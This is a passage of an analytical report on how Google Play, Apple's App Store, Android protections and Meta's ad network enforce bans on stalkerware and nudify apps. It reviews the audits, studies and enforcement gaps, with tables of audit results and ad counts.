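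Until late 2021, Google Play carried the whole remote-camera app. The developer then split it into a viewer for the watcher's phone, which stayed on Google Play, and a surveillance app for the other person's phone, available from the developer's website. Versions of the viewer released after the ban linked to the sideloaded app, which broke the rule against leading users to non-compliant software. Apart from those links, a reviewer who examined only the viewer would find little to object to. The missing flag is arguably a lesser breach, because the viewer doesn't collect data from the phone it runs on.

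Rebranding took less work than either of these changes. In February 2024 the seller that had openly marketed its product for spying on partners renamed it and began describing it as a parental monitoring tool. The app worked and looked the same. It had a record of data breaches, so the seller may have wanted to escape bad publicity as much as Google's rules. The seller of the parental-control app instead kept two brands, a family-safety app with a panic button for the store and a far more invasive product for its website.

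Apps that stayed in the store complied slowly. The parental-control app kept its access to call logs and texts for 11 months after Google's deadline, and it added the required flag almost three years late. Some developers complied with a rule in ways that defeated its purpose. When Android began requiring apps to show a visible notice while running certain tasks in the background, the parental-control app gave its notice a transparent icon, and its sister product labeled its notice "Foreground Service". Few people would recognize either as a warning that someone was watching them.

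Vijay and colleagues conclude that store rules displaced abusive functions rather than eliminating them. Their evidence supports this for the products they studied, since functions that disappeared from the store versions remained available from the same sellers a few clicks away. But this evidence covers only supply. The study did not count installations or victims, so it can't show how many would-be abusers went to the developer's website for those functions, settled for the weaker store app, or gave up.

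The choice of products may also make displacement look more complete than it was. The researchers picked families that had been active recently and whose old versions they could still obtain, so a seller who quit after the 2020 ban would not have qualified. One of the four had never been on Google Play, so the store ban could not have displaced it. The researchers bought no subscriptions, although they could inspect the code of paid functions in apps they obtained free. They did not examine iPhone apps.

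### Following the money

In *Analyzing the Monetization Ecosystem of Stalkerware*, Gibson, Frost and colleagues (2022) studied how a much larger sample of these apps earned money. They searched the code of 6,432 Android apps for signs of advertising and payment services. The apps came from a list kept by the Coalition Against Stalkerware, an alliance of security companies and organizations that support survivors of domestic violence. They found at least one source of income in 67% of the apps.

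Only 27% of the apps contained code for displaying ads, but 99% of those used AdMob, Google's service for placing ads inside other companies' apps. Most of these used no other ad service. Google could therefore cut off a source of income as well as refuse to promote the apps. AdMob's terms already prohibited stalkerware, and Gibson and colleagues recommended that Google enforce them.

They also compared apps that first appeared in the year before the store ban with apps that appeared in the year after. Code for Google Play's billing system was in 57% of the earlier group and 15% of the later one. The researchers read this as a shift to other payment companies, but the comparison is weak evidence for that. They limited the later group to apps that were not on Google Play, and Google's billing system works only for apps that are, so the drop partly reflects how they built the groups. Mentions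 of PayPal, Square and Visa were also less common in the later group, whereas a move to those companies would have made them more common. Sellers may have moved payment to their own websites, where a search of the app's code would miss it.

In August 2021, ten months after the ban, Google Play still offered 145 apps from the coalition's list, and by the end of October it offered 129. Nobody can calculate an enforcement rate from these numbers without knowing how many listed apps were in the store when the ban began. Some of these apps may also have been dual-use software that the security companies had listed too readily.

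Gibson and colleagues examined 16 apps whose store pages mentioned tracking or hidden icons. Twelve failed to show the required icon while running in the background, and only two displayed proper notifications. One let the user disguise it as a calculator, a calendar or a note-taking app. Another did no monitoring and only directed the user to a file outside the store. The researchers had picked suspicious apps, so the failure rate doesn't apply to the whole store, but anyone who installed and opened these apps could have found the violations.

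Nine of the 16 were entirely free, with no ads or paid upgrades, so refusing payment or advertising would not have affected them directly. In the spam trade, by contrast, Levchenko and colleagues found that three banks handled almost all the money. Gibson and colleagues attributed the weak effect of Google's ban partly to the many ways stalkerware sellers can now collect payment.

### Searching Google Play in 15 languages

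A store can also make harmful apps harder to find. *A Global Survey of Android Dual-Use Applications Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance* (Almansoori, Gallardo and colleagues, 2022) tested whether Google Play did this in languages other than English. For 47 days between April and June 2020, the researchers ran searches an abuser might try, in 15 languages and 27 countries, and collected 51,868 apps. A classifier picked out likely dual-use apps from their descriptions, and a researcher checked samples by hand. The study estimated that 3,988 of the apps could be used to spy on a partner, although the calculation it describes gives about 3,430.

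Google Play returned no results for some searches that openly referred to spying on a partner. In English it blocked 23 of the 41 searches the researchers had prepared, or 56%, according to the paper's detailed results, though its summary gives 80%. In nine of the 15 languages it blocked none. An abuser could also get around the block by translating or slightly rewording the search. The store also suggested another 97 searches about partner surveillance in Malay and Indonesian and 56 in Spanish.

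Store descriptions rarely helped reviewers identify dual-use apps, since only three of the apps openly offered to help spy on a partner. The apps' code was not much more useful. Almansoori and colleagues trained software to separate dual-use apps from harmless ones by features such as the permissions they requested. At its most precise setting, 40% of the apps it flagged were harmless, and it missed 30% of the dual-use apps. When they adjusted it to catch 96% of them, most of the apps it flagged were harmless. An app that tracks a phone's owner can request much the same access as one that helps the owner find the phone. Face-swap apps present the same difficulty.

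In 2018, an earlier team used English searches in the United States to identify 2,473 dual-use apps. By 2020, 83% of them were gone from Google Play. Almansoori and colleagues suspected that Google's new policies were responsible, but they finished their main round of searches before either 2020 ban took effect. Google's 2018 limits on apps' access to call logs and texts and ordinary turnover may have contributed. Many of the missing apps were still available on unofficial download sites.

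The researchers searched again in February 2022, in the same 15 languages, and estimated that the results included 2,025 dual-use apps, about half the 2020 figure. But they searched for one day instead of 47 and found about half as many apps of any kind. Dual-use apps made up 7.7% of the results in 2020 and 7.3% in 2022. By these figures, the bans barely changed how often someone searching for such tools would find one. However, the estimates rest on small hand-checked samples, and a dual-use app that obeyed the new notification rule would still count as dual-use.

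### Ads aimed at parents

Slashdot's *'Stalkerware' Phone Spying Apps Have Escaped Google's Ad Ban* reported that, days after the ban began, the news site TechCrunch found seven stalkerware companies still advertising in Google's search results. TechRadar's *Ads for spying apps are evading Google filters* reported that Google said it checked an ad's text, images and the page it led to, among other signals. One of the products was now marketed to parents, but earlier versions of its website had offered to help catch a cheating spouse.

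Reporters kept finding stalkerware ads after the ban. In October 2021 TechCrunch identified five app makers that were using the parental exemption to advertise, and Google removed the ads, according to TechRadar. The apps remained available, presumably because they had never depended on Google Play. Malwarebytes' *Stalkerware advertising ban by Google a welcome, if incomplete, step* (2020) had already described an app on Twitter that turned to marketing itself as a parental tool. Twitter had taken down the app's ad, which showed a man in bed checking his phone under the words "What is she hiding from you?", and the app's website later presented the app as a tool for parents.

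By May 2022 some advertisers no longer disguised what they were selling. MIT Technology Review's *Google is failing to enforce its own ban on ads for stalkerware* confirmed findings by the security company Certo that searches about monitoring a wife or girlfriend commonly returned ads offering to do so. Some promised to show a spouse's text messages. Google removed some of the ads after the magazine pointed them out, but others were still running when the article appeared.

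Certo also found that the companies, whose websites talked about protecting children, had bought ads against searches about reading a partner's messages. Ad networks already have this information, because advertisers choose the searches they bid on. A rule that compared a product's stated purpose with the searches its seller bid on would have caught these companies without anyone examining the app. Sellers could respond by bidding on broader terms, but then they would pay for clicks from many people who had no interest in spying on anyone.

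Google's wording filters wrongly rejected ads from some firms that sell protection against stalkerware, because the ads contained the word "stalkerware". The cryptocurrency ban had raised the same problem.

Like other outside audits, these checks can't measure an enforcement rate, but they show that the violations were easy to find. When Google later reorganized the policy, it kept both the ban on partner surveillance and the exceptions for parents and private investigators, according to PPC Land.

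### Protections inside the phone

An app store can't inspect apps installed from elsewhere, but the operating system can restrict any app on the phone, so it remains a control point after sideloading. Android has added many such restrictions. For example, phones running Android 12 or later show an icon whenever an app uses the camera or microphone, even if the app didn't come from Google Play.

Other protections are easier to avoid because Google wants old apps to keep working. Each Android app declares the version of Android it was built for, and many new restrictions apply only to apps that declare a recent version. Google Play requires this, but a seller that distributes its app from its own website can keep declaring an old version. Vijay and colleagues found that the products sold outside the store did this for years.

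*Thwart Me If You Can* (Jadhav, Bao and Bindschaedler, 2025) examined 8,421 stalkerware samples, collected up to December 2022, to see whether Android's changes had reduced what the apps could do. It grouped the samples by the version of Android each was built for and found that no surveillance function disappeared after Google restricted it. For example, Android 11 narrowed apps' access to phone numbers, but 136 of the 335 samples built for that version or later could still log calls.

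That is 41%, compared with 54% of the whole collection, so the function may have become less common. Jadhav and colleagues are reluctant to read much into such differences because a few product families supply many of the samples for particular versions. Their method also can't show how well a function works. An app may contain code for logging calls that fails on a newer phone or works only if the installer completes several extra steps.

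Android's permission system assumes that the person tapping "allow" is the person whose data is at stake, but with stalkerware that person is the abuser. Many of the samples told the installer how to grant lasting access and avoid the phone's power-saving limits, and 765 of them, or 9%, only explained how to install something else. Google Play Protect did not flag these guides because they requested no access to data. Detailed instructions help UI-bound abusers, who could not have worked out the steps alone, though each extra step gives them another chance to fail.

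The hardest gap to close is in Android's accessibility services, which let screen readers and other aids for disabled people read the display and press buttons for the user. Vijay and colleagues studied four product families, and the sideloaded versions of three used these services to read messages from other apps. Google can't switch the services off without harming the people who need them. It has since made them harder for sideloaded apps to use, and Jadhav and colleagues expect the restrictions introduced from Android 14 onward to have a significant effect, but their samples are too old to test this. Vijay and colleagues still found the technique in releases from 2024 and 2025, but did not measure how often it succeeds on the newest phones.

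Jadhav and colleagues propose a delay before an app can receive permanent access, so that an abuser with only a few minutes could not finish the installation. Vijay and colleagues want Android to show repeated warnings that nobody can dismiss when an app hides its icon while reading the phone's location. If a warning after installation leads the victim to remove the app, however, the abuser will notice and may escalate. Stopping the sale or the installation avoids that danger, which is a reason to act in the store and the ad network even though neither stops all stalkerware.

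A store's rules can improve the apps that stay in it, but they don't apply to apps that leave for sideloading. *Surveillance Disguised as Protection* (2025) compared 20 sideloaded parental-control apps with 20 from Google Play. Of the sideloaded apps, half had no privacy policy and eight showed technical signs associated with stalkerware.

Protections of this kind would do much less against nudify apps. Stalkerware has to run on the victim's phone, so that phone's operating system can warn the victim or interfere with the app. A nudify app runs on the abuser's phone or a remote server, so a warning would go to the person who chose to use it.

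### Counts of victims and action against sellers

The figure people most often cite against the bans is Avast's report that encounters with mobile stalkerware rose 239% worldwide between 2020 and 2023. Vijay and colleagues quote it as evidence that stalkerware persists despite Google's rules, but it is weak evidence about whether the rules work. A security company sees only its own customers' phones, and its count can rise because it has more customers or has learned to recognize more apps. The figure also has no comparison group.

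Another company's count for part of that period is less alarming. Kaspersky's *The State of Stalkerware in 2023* (2024) recorded 31,031 affected users in 2023, up 6% from 29,312 the year before. The two figures cover different periods and different customers, so neither refutes the other. Each covers only phones with that company's security software, which an abuser with access to the phone can remove.

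Regulators can act against sellers that app stores can't reach. In September 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, banned Support King, the company behind an app called SpyFone, from the surveillance business. MIT Technology Review described the ban as the first order of its kind. The commission based its case on the company's illegal harvesting and sharing of people's data and its poor security. Installing such an app on an adult's phone without consent was illegal in the United States, but courts had convicted only a handful of people of it.

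An order like this applies to a company wherever it sells, including its own website, but it stops only one seller at a time. Vijay and colleagues looked for shared servers, code libraries and developer contacts among the four product families they studied and found nothing significant. The sellers appeared to be competitors with separate systems, and some ran blogs ranking themselves above their rivals. Shutting one down would leave the others' technology untouched, and its customers could switch to one of the others.

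## How well do app stores keep out nudify apps?

Google's stalkerware rules dealt largely with how sellers described and presented an app, so sellers changed the description and kept the functions. Nudify apps pose the same problem for both Apple and Google. Both companies forbid them, but in 2026 researchers kept finding dozens by searching the stores for ordinary words. The companies then removed many of those apps, usually after someone had sent them a list.

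### What the rules forbid

Google Play bans "depictions of sexual nudity" and sexualized poses by people wearing little or nothing. It also bans apps that demean or objectify people, such as those that "claim to undress people or see through clothing", even if the seller calls them pranks. The Tech Transparency Project's *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores* quotes both rules. The word "claim" weakens the second rule, because a nudify app can be sold as a photo editor without any such claim, and a reviewer then has to find out what it can produce. Google's separate rule for generative AI apps requires them to block prohibited material, however they are labeled.

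Until October 2026, Apple relied on a broad rule against content that is offensive, "in exceptionally poor taste, or just plain creepy", including "overtly sexual or pornographic material". Reviewers could reject any nudify app under this rule, but it didn't require developers of ordinary face-swap apps to install a nudity filter.

Apple changed its guidelines on October 16, according to *Apple’s new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification* (Mendes, 2026). One change was to guideline 1.2, which covers apps that carry user-generated content. The Chinese news report *苹果App Store新规落地，AI深度伪造迎来最严审核* (IT之家, 2026) says such apps need a filter for objectionable material, a way to report it, the power to expel users who post it, and published contact details. The guideline now names non-consensual intimate images among the problems these apps must deal with. *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln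 gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes* (Rechsteiner, 2026) reports that this includes images made with AI, and that an app that fails to prevent and remove them risks losing its listing.

The other change is a new guideline, 2.5.19, that prohibits apps that show reviewers one purpose and switch on another, such as nudification, after approval. Apple can remove the app and expel the developer from the program that lets companies publish in its store.

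Apple already had grounds to reject these apps, so the changes mostly affect who has to act and how Apple can punish deception. A face-swap developer can no longer claim that Apple never asked for a filter. If a developer hides a nudify function, Apple can now punish the hiding itself, without arguing over whether a particular picture is in poor taste. Reviewers still can't tell whether the person in a photo consented, but they mostly don't need to, because an app that turns a clothed photo into a nude one breaks Apple's older ban on pornographic material either way.

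The announcement came three days after the Tech Transparency Project, which ran the year's main audits of both stores, asked Apple to comment on its latest findings. Apple was also under pressure from others, including San Francisco officials, who had asked it to remove eight apps, so the timing doesn't establish what prompted the change.

### Three audits in one year

The Tech Transparency Project published its first audit of the year on January 27. Its researchers searched both stores for terms such as "nudify" and "undress" and tested dozens of the top results, plus dozens more apps from a list CNBC gave them. They uploaded AI-generated photos of fictional women and asked the apps to undress them. With face-swap apps, they tried to put the woman's face on a nude body. They used only free features. If an app had no free features, they judged it by the picture templates on its home screen.

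The group found 55 nudify apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's App Store. Since 38 were in both stores, there were 64 different apps. After the group and CNBC contacted the companies, Apple removed 27 apps by the group's count and Google removed 31, a little over half in each case. Apple also warned other developers that they risked removal.

The second audit, the Tech Transparency Project's *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps*, came out on April 15. This time the researchers set up new accounts on an iPhone and an Android phone, searched for seven terms, and tested the first ten results for each, including any sponsored ones. Many apps came up more than once, leaving 46 different apps in Apple's store and 49 in Google's. Of these, 18 on Apple (39.1%) and 20 on Google (40.8%) could make a clothed woman appear nude or scantily clad.

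Apple removed 15 apps after this audit and Google removed seven. If the companies received only the apps from the main searches, 18 for Apple and 20 for Google, Apple removed 83% of its list and Google 35%. Both shares are lower if the lists also included the offending apps found through the stores' autocomplete suggestions, nine at Apple and two at Google.

In October the Tech Transparency Project examined which nudify apps a child could install. For *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026), researchers created two Apple and two Google accounts for a 13-year-old American boy. They turned on parental controls for one account of each pair, limiting it to apps rated suitable for 13 and requiring a parent's approval for every download. They searched for 14 terms and tested the first 15 results for each. The four accounts had access to 135 nudify apps between them.

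Parental controls blocked only some of the apps. The restricted Apple account could still download 24 and the restricted Google account 51, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nudify Apps on Apple and Google Teen Accounts* (2026), which summarizes the Guardian's coverage. The controls filter by age rating, and the ratings are based on information from developers. Google had told the group in April that an outside body, the International Age Rating Coalition, sets the ratings on Google Play, but that body also starts with what the developer reports. A parent asked to approve one of these downloads would have seen what looked like an ordinary photo app rated for teenagers.

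Both companies removed some of the 135 apps, but the copies already on the test phones kept working. Removal only stops new installations, so an installed app that processes images on a remote server works as long as its operator runs the server.

| Audit | How researchers chose the apps | Nudify apps found | Lifetime downloads | Lifetime revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Top results for terms such as "nudify", plus CNBC's list | 55 on Google, 47 on Apple | 705 million | $117 million |
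| April | Top 10 results for seven terms | 20 of 49 on Google, 18 of 46 on Apple | 483 million | $122 million |
| October | Top 15 results for 14 terms, on a 13-year-old's accounts | 135 across both stores | 5.5 billion | $3.9 billion |

### Why the three audits show no trend

The researchers used a different method each time, so the table can't reliably show whether enforcement collapsed over the summer. In January they counted every offending app they could find, with help from CNBC's list. In April they measured the share of top results that were offending apps, which is the only one of the three headline figures with a denominator. In October they doubled the number of search terms and looked further down each list of results. People use some of the added terms, such as "AI photo editor", for innocent reasons. A wider search finds more offending apps even if the store hasn't changed.

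Changes to the stores, though, would have made even an exact repeat of the April audit misleading. In October both companies blocked searches for "nudify", "undress", "deepnude" and "deepfake" on the teenage accounts, and Apple also blocked "AI NSFW", so Apple had blocked five of April's seven search terms and Google four. Rerunning the seven searches would have turned up far fewer nudify apps, without showing whether any had left the stores. The test didn't cover whether adults' accounts had the same blocks. Google had earlier blocked searches about spying on a partner, and a slight rewording got around that block too.

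The three audits also don't use a single definition of a nudify app. In the January and April audits, an app counted if it would put the woman in a bikini. Google's ban on "minimally clothed" subjects in suggestive poses arguably covers this, but developers disagreed. One maker of a companion app replied that "swimwear is not sexual content under any standard definition". A lawyer for a large face-swap app said that Google had investigated after the January audit and found the app "in full compliance with all Google Play policies". If that is right, Google left up at least one of the 55 apps because it read its own rule more narrowly than the researchers did.

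Some of the January apps also improved without leaving the store. When the researchers retested three of them in the spring, the apps no longer produced nudes but still produced bikini pictures. A Polish developer, whose dress-up app had over 10 million downloads, released a stricter Android version on the day it replied to the group. Removal counts don't include these fixes, which suggest that some developers only needed to be told about the problem. Stores could have told them before approving the apps by running the same simple test.

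The audits give a minimum number of apps that could make a fake nude image of a stranger and had passed review by the dates of the searches. They also show that a person with no technical skill could find these apps in minutes. Like other outside audits, they can't measure the enforcement rate.

### 5.5 billion downloads

The download totals are cited more widely than the methods behind them. They are estimates from the analytics firm AppMagic of each app's lifetime downloads worldwide. They make no sense as a measure of abuse, because they change with the list of apps being counted. The total fell by a third between January and April, which can't happen to the lifetime downloads of a fixed set of apps, and then grew more than elevenfold by October.

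The October total averages about 41 million downloads per app, compared with 11 million for the 64 apps in January. An average that high suggests the October count includes large general-purpose photo and video editors, which searches such as "AI video generator" would bring up. Most people install those editors for tasks such as sharpening a picture or animating a photo of a pet.

The revenue figure has the same problem. The $3.9 billion includes subscriptions bought for any feature, and the audits can't separate out what people paid to undress someone. Apple and Google take up to 30% of purchases inside these apps, so they have earned money from apps that break their rules. How much of that money came from abuse is unknown, and applying a guessed fraction to the published totals wouldn't give a reliable estimate.

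A better measure would be based on how people use the apps. An operator's server logs would show how many uploaded photos the app turned into nudes, and a court or regulator might obtain those logs. Researchers could also ask phone owners what they had done with such apps, as Thorn asked young people, but with a much larger sample.

### Face-swap apps that never mention nudity

The Tech Transparency Project's audits relied mainly on suspicious search terms. In May 2026, Daffalla and colleagues at Cornell and Georgetown published an audit based on an innocent one, "face swap". They searched both stores, scrolled to the end of the results and left out the ads, which gave them 210 apps from each store.

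Only 155 of these apps qualified for testing. The researchers wanted to know whether someone could target a particular person, so an app had to accept two pictures of the user's choice, one for the face and one for the body. Of the excluded apps, 82 had no face-swap feature and another 50 offered only bodies that the developer supplied. The other excluded apps handled only video, live camera or group pictures, crashed, were no longer listed, or were unsuitable for reasons such as language.

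The researchers tested each remaining app by hand with four pairs of AI-generated images of men and women with lighter and darker skin. They paid when an app asked for money. If an app failed with a vague error, they tried again with clothed pictures to check that it worked at all, and counted it as safe only if that swap succeeded.

| Result | Apple (85 apps) | Google (70 apps) | Both (155 apps) |
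|---|---|---|---|
| Made all four nude images | 68 (80.0%) | 41 (58.6%) | 109 (70%) |
| Made some and refused others | 7 (8.2%) | 9 (12.9%) | 16 (10%) |
| Refused all four | 10 (11.8%) | 20 (28.6%) | 30 (19%) |

The researchers call the 109 apps in the top row unsafe. The 16 partly safe apps in the middle row are nearly as bad for a victim, because an abuser needs only one picture to get through. If they also count as failures, the failure rate rises to 81%. Eight of the 16 failed only on images of people with darker skin, so their filters protected those people less than others.

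None of the store descriptions mentioned nudification. The researchers checked whether the uses an app advertised, such as jokes, celebrities or pictures of friends, were associated with its safety, hoping that a listing's wording might give stores an early signal. They found no association. Some apps displayed warnings against explicit uploads and then carried out the swap anyway. Reviewers would have had to upload a picture to find out whether an app was safe, because they would have learned very little from its listing or the messages inside it.

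Sixty-one of the 109 unsafe apps charged for the face-swap feature, at an average price of $5.47. The Tech Transparency Project used only free features, so its researchers had to judge paid apps like these by the templates on display and could have missed any with a harmless-looking home screen. For this reason, the three audits probably understate the problem.

Eric Zeng, one of the study's three authors, told Indicator that the underlying models were not designed to avoid this use, and that neither the developers nor the stores were taking the necessary precautions. This is consistent with a market in which small companies buy or download a general tool and put an interface on it. The missing safeguard is small, since a filter that recognizes nudity in an uploaded picture is ordinary software, and 30 of the tested apps had one that worked on all four pairs.

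### Does Google's rule explain the gap?

Apple's apps did worse than Google's by 21 percentage points. Daffalla and colleagues compared all three outcomes in the table with a chi-squared test and got p = 0.012, which means that differences at least this large would turn up by chance about 12 times in 1,000 if the store made no difference. The test doesn't apply to the 80% and 58.6% alone, but chance is an unlikely explanation for that gap too.

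The researchers suggest Google's rule for generative AI apps as one possible explanation, since Apple had no equivalent at the time. The audit can't confirm this because the two stores also differ in other ways.

Between the day the researchers collected the listings and the day they tried to install the apps, 27 of Google's listings and 16 of Apple's disappeared. Some may have moved to a new address. But if Google was deleting unsafe apps faster than Apple, the apps left to test would look safer on Google Play because of those removals, not because of the rule. The mix of developers may also differ between the stores. And a chi-squared test treats every app as independent, although some developers publish in both stores. In the January audit, 38 of 64 apps were in both.

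Researchers could use that overlap for a cleaner test by taking only the apps that the same developer sells in both stores and counting how often the Android version refuses a nude image that the iPhone version accepts. The developer and usually the model would be the same, so a consistent difference would be hard to explain by anything but the store. The January audit contains only one such pair, too few to support a conclusion, and its result goes against the theory. The iPhone version of a video app refused to undress the test figure, and the Android version did it.

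Repeating the face-swap audit in 2027 with the same search, images and criteria would be another way to test the effect of Apple's October change. If Apple's figure has fallen toward Google's and Google's hasn't changed, the rule becomes a much better explanation. The May audit can serve as the "before" measurement, but it isn't ideal because months of press coverage and removals came between it and the rule. Researchers would also want to ask developers when and why they added a filter.

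Even if the rule accounts for the whole gap, its effect is limited. If Apple's apps had been unsafe at Google's rate, about 50 of the 85 would still have made every nude image, compared with the 68 that did. Well over half of the apps tested on Google Play had no working safeguard despite a rule requiring one, which suggests that Google was relying on developers to comply and not checking whether they did, as with loan apps.

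### Apps that changed after approval

In all these audits, an app behaved the same way for the researcher as for any other customer. On November 2, 2026, the magazine WIRED and the nonprofit research group AI Forensics described a network of apps that could behave differently for different users. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the apps were presented as tools for language tutoring, workout coaching or editing pet photos. After installation, the app contacted a remote server, which controlled whether the user saw the advertised tool or a deepfake generator.

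The basis for the server's decision is only partly clear. One trigger the researchers identified was installing the app after clicking an explicit ad on one of Meta's platforms. In one case that AI Forensics studied closely, someone who found the app through the store got hairstyle and outfit editing, while someone who came from the ad could get a web page, loaded inside the same app, that made sexual images. This technique, called cloaking, hides the sexual features from app store reviewers, who don't normally arrive through an advertiser's link. The researchers behind the other audits didn't arrive that way either, so they would have recorded such an app as harmless.

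The "over 400 apps" reported in the stores were not all on sale at once, as 林 (2026) points out in *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞*. AI Forensics traced 444 app records through the settings of related websites and through ads. On September 11, 27 of them were on Google Play and 21 in Apple's store, about a tenth of the total. The stores did not necessarily block the rest, because developers may have withdrawn some apps themselves or never published them.

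Apple removed 19 apps after journalists gave it the web domains involved. Google had removed most of the nudify apps in its store before WIRED asked about them, and did not comment. Apple blamed the developers. It said it had reviewed every app and that "these apps complied with our rules when we reviewed them". According to Apple, the developers then replaced the website from which each app drew its content and promoted the apps through pornographic ads on another company's platform.

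This explanation is plausible and consistent with what the researchers found, but it is weaker as a defense, because an app that loads its main screen from a website can change at any moment, and anyone who approves one knows that. Apple had published guideline 2.5.19 two weeks earlier, which forbids this conduct and sets a penalty for it but doesn't help anyone notice the switch.

AI Forensics' method for finding the network may be more useful to the stores than the new guideline. The group examined one suspicious app, looked at the websites connected with it, and followed the shared settings to the rest of the 444 apps, without having to get each one to reveal its real function. Apple's quick removals suggest that it could match apps to domains once it had the domains. If so, Apple could start from any app it has already banned and automatically search its catalog for others that load the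 same sites. Developers would respond by separating their sites, which would cost them money and time for each app. Stores could also open a sample of apps through their ads, since advertisers have to show the real product to potential customers.

### Why X and Grok stayed

Apple and Google removed 58 small nudify apps in January but kept listing the two best known, X and the separate Grok app. X users had just spent weeks using Grok to undress women in images. Three Democratic senators and a coalition of women's and advocacy groups asked both companies to remove both apps. Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI ‘nudify’ apps* noted that they were still available when the January audit appeared. That month, Grok was the first unpaid result for "nudify" in Apple's store.

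Apple privately warned xAI that it would remove Grok if the abuse continued, and approved an updated version only after xAI had added safeguards, according to IT之家. Refusing an update is a milder sanction than removal, and a store can use it on a company it doesn't want to expel. By the spring, the pressure seemed to have helped. The Tech Transparency Project found that Grok's iPhone and Android apps now blocked attempts to undress women in uploaded photos, so it left Grok out of its April count. But regulators in Britain, the European Union and California had also opened investigations in January, so it is unclear how much of the change was due to Apple.

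Apple and Google declined to comment on the January audit, so their reasons for treating X and Grok differently from the apps they removed can only be inferred. A difference in purpose is not a convincing explanation. Undressing people is a small part of what X, a social network, and Grok, a chatbot, do, but the companies did not remove only dedicated nudify tools. Many of the apps in the audit were general video generators and face-swap apps, whose developers could have made the same argument.

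A second explanation is that xAI hosted the model and could fix the fault, so a threat had a good chance of working. Apple also gave some small developers a warning first, and its June 2026 guidelines made this a formal procedure. A developer with content violations has to respond and may lose its listing until it can show improvements, according to MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026). The same guidelines allow immediate removal for "egregious or repeated behavior". Any reading of "egregious" that covers a photo editor with 10,000 downloads would probably also cover Grok in the first week of January.

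The remaining explanation is the developer's size. Apple may get a complaint if it removes an unknown developer's app, but removing X would upset millions of users and one of the richest men in the world, and start a political argument about censorship. No document shows that this decided the matter, but it fits the pattern better than the other two reasons. The face-swap audit gives a little indirect support. Daffalla and colleagues had wondered whether popular apps would be safer because the stores watch them more closely, but found no significant relationship between popularity and safety in either store. Apple and Google could settle the question by publishing how many warnings they give before a removal, and how long they wait, separately for large and small developers.

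Apple's gentler treatment of Grok secured a promise about one listing, but even after Grok's own apps improved, the model could still be used to undress someone through another app in the store. In its April audit, the Tech Transparency Project tested a small chat app that used Grok to generate pictures, and the app produced a topless image of the woman in the uploaded photo. The developer, based in Tokyo, said he hadn't known Grok could do that. He tightened the settings, changed the app's name and raised its age rating from 16 to 18.

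## How well do ad networks keep out nudify ads?

The pornographic ads that Apple complained about ran on Meta's platforms, Facebook and Instagram. Meta forbids ads for nudify tools and says it reviews ads before they run, yet outside researchers have found tens of thousands of nudify ads on those platforms. These researchers know more about Meta's ad network than any other, largely because Meta keeps a public ad database, the Ad Library.

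### The suit against CrushAI

In June 2025 Meta sued Joy Timeline HK Limited, the Hong Kong company behind a group of nudify sites called CrushAI. According to Duffy's *Meta sues maker of explicit deepfake app for dodging its rules*, the complaint counted more than 87,000 rule-breaking ads by February 2025. The company had allegedly bought them through at least 170 business accounts and shown them on more than 135 Facebook pages. Some captions openly offered to strip the person in an uploaded photo, so a search for a few phrases could have caught those ads.

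CrushAI depended on ads on Meta. In January 2025 the newsletter Faked Up and 404 Media reported that 90% of its traffic came from Meta's platforms. A year later, the ten busiest nudify sites got only about 6% of their visits from social media and display ads. Size probably explains much of the difference. Indicator found in early 2026 that the ads on Meta typically promoted smaller services, while the most popular ones relied on referrals from adult websites and seemed to have steady repeat customers. An ad ban would therefore hurt small and new sellers most, and it might even help established ones by reducing competition.

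Alongside the suit, Meta's *Taking Action Against 'Nudify' Apps* announced new software that would look for nudify ads, even ones that showed no nudity, using a longer list of suspicious phrases and emojis. Matching technology would find copies of ads Meta had already removed. Meta had also broken up four networks of accounts that year. Since late March it had sent other companies more than 3,800 web addresses of nudify services through Lantern, a program in which technology companies exchange warnings about child exploitation. Facebook and Instagram already blocked searches for words such as "nudify" and "undress", but this doesn't stop ads, which reach people who haven't searched for anything.

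Neither Meta nor the press appears to have reported how Meta's suit ended. A November 2026 letter from a group of senators mentioned the suit among Meta's past measures but gave no result (U.S. Senate, 2026). Even a complete win would bind only one seller. As Meta was announcing the suit, Indicator quickly found 13 active ads for a CrushAI site and more than 100 for other nudify services.

### What an 85.7% removal rate leaves out

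Indicator has kept counting nudify ads on Meta's platforms since then. Its most recent audit, published in September 2026, found at least 11,336 that had appeared since February. Meta eventually removed 85.7% of them and took no action against the other 1,616.

| Period | Nudify ads Indicator found | Further detail |
|---|---|---|
| First months after June 11, 2025 | 4,215 | For 15 services; seen by 359,547 people in the EU and UK |
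| All of 2025 | Over 25,000 | |
| December 4, 2025 to early 2026 | 4,431 | For 13 websites and 6 apps; some appeared to be scams that delivered no nudes |
| February to early September 2026 | 11,336 | Meta removed 85.7% |

The periods overlap, so the counts can't be added together. They average about 2,100 ads a month in 2025 and 1,600 a month from February 2026, but the drop is weak evidence of improvement because researchers find only the sellers they know how to look for. All the counts are minimums, and the true totals may be far higher. Between January and November 2026, AI Forensics matched more than 84,000 ads to the 444 disguised apps it had traced.

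Meta's count for that network was much lower. After WIRED sent it more than 400 web domains connected with the apps, Meta identified just over 3,000 ads linked to them and said it had already removed most of those ads. The two counts may be based on different definitions, since an ad can lead straight to an app store without mentioning any of the domains. If that explains the gap, blocking domains would miss most of the network's ads.

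As in the app store audits, the sample leaves out items rejected at the start, so Meta's true enforcement rate would be higher than 85.7%. But the share of views that Meta prevented could be much lower, because many ads are short-lived. Some nudify ads in the Ad Library ran for only a day or two, and removing such an ad a week later prevents no views. In July 2026, the Tech Transparency Project could not tell whether Meta had deleted ads during their scheduled run or afterward.

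To calculate how much exposure Meta prevented, researchers would need to know when each ad started, when Meta stopped it, how many views it had by then and how many more the advertiser had paid for, which could be roughly estimated from the unspent budget. They would also need to know how many ads Meta rejected before they ran. Only Meta has these data. The public can see how many people an ad reached in the EU and the UK, where Meta keeps ads in its Ad Library for a year. In the United States, an ad that isn't about politics or social issues disappears from the library as soon as it stops running.

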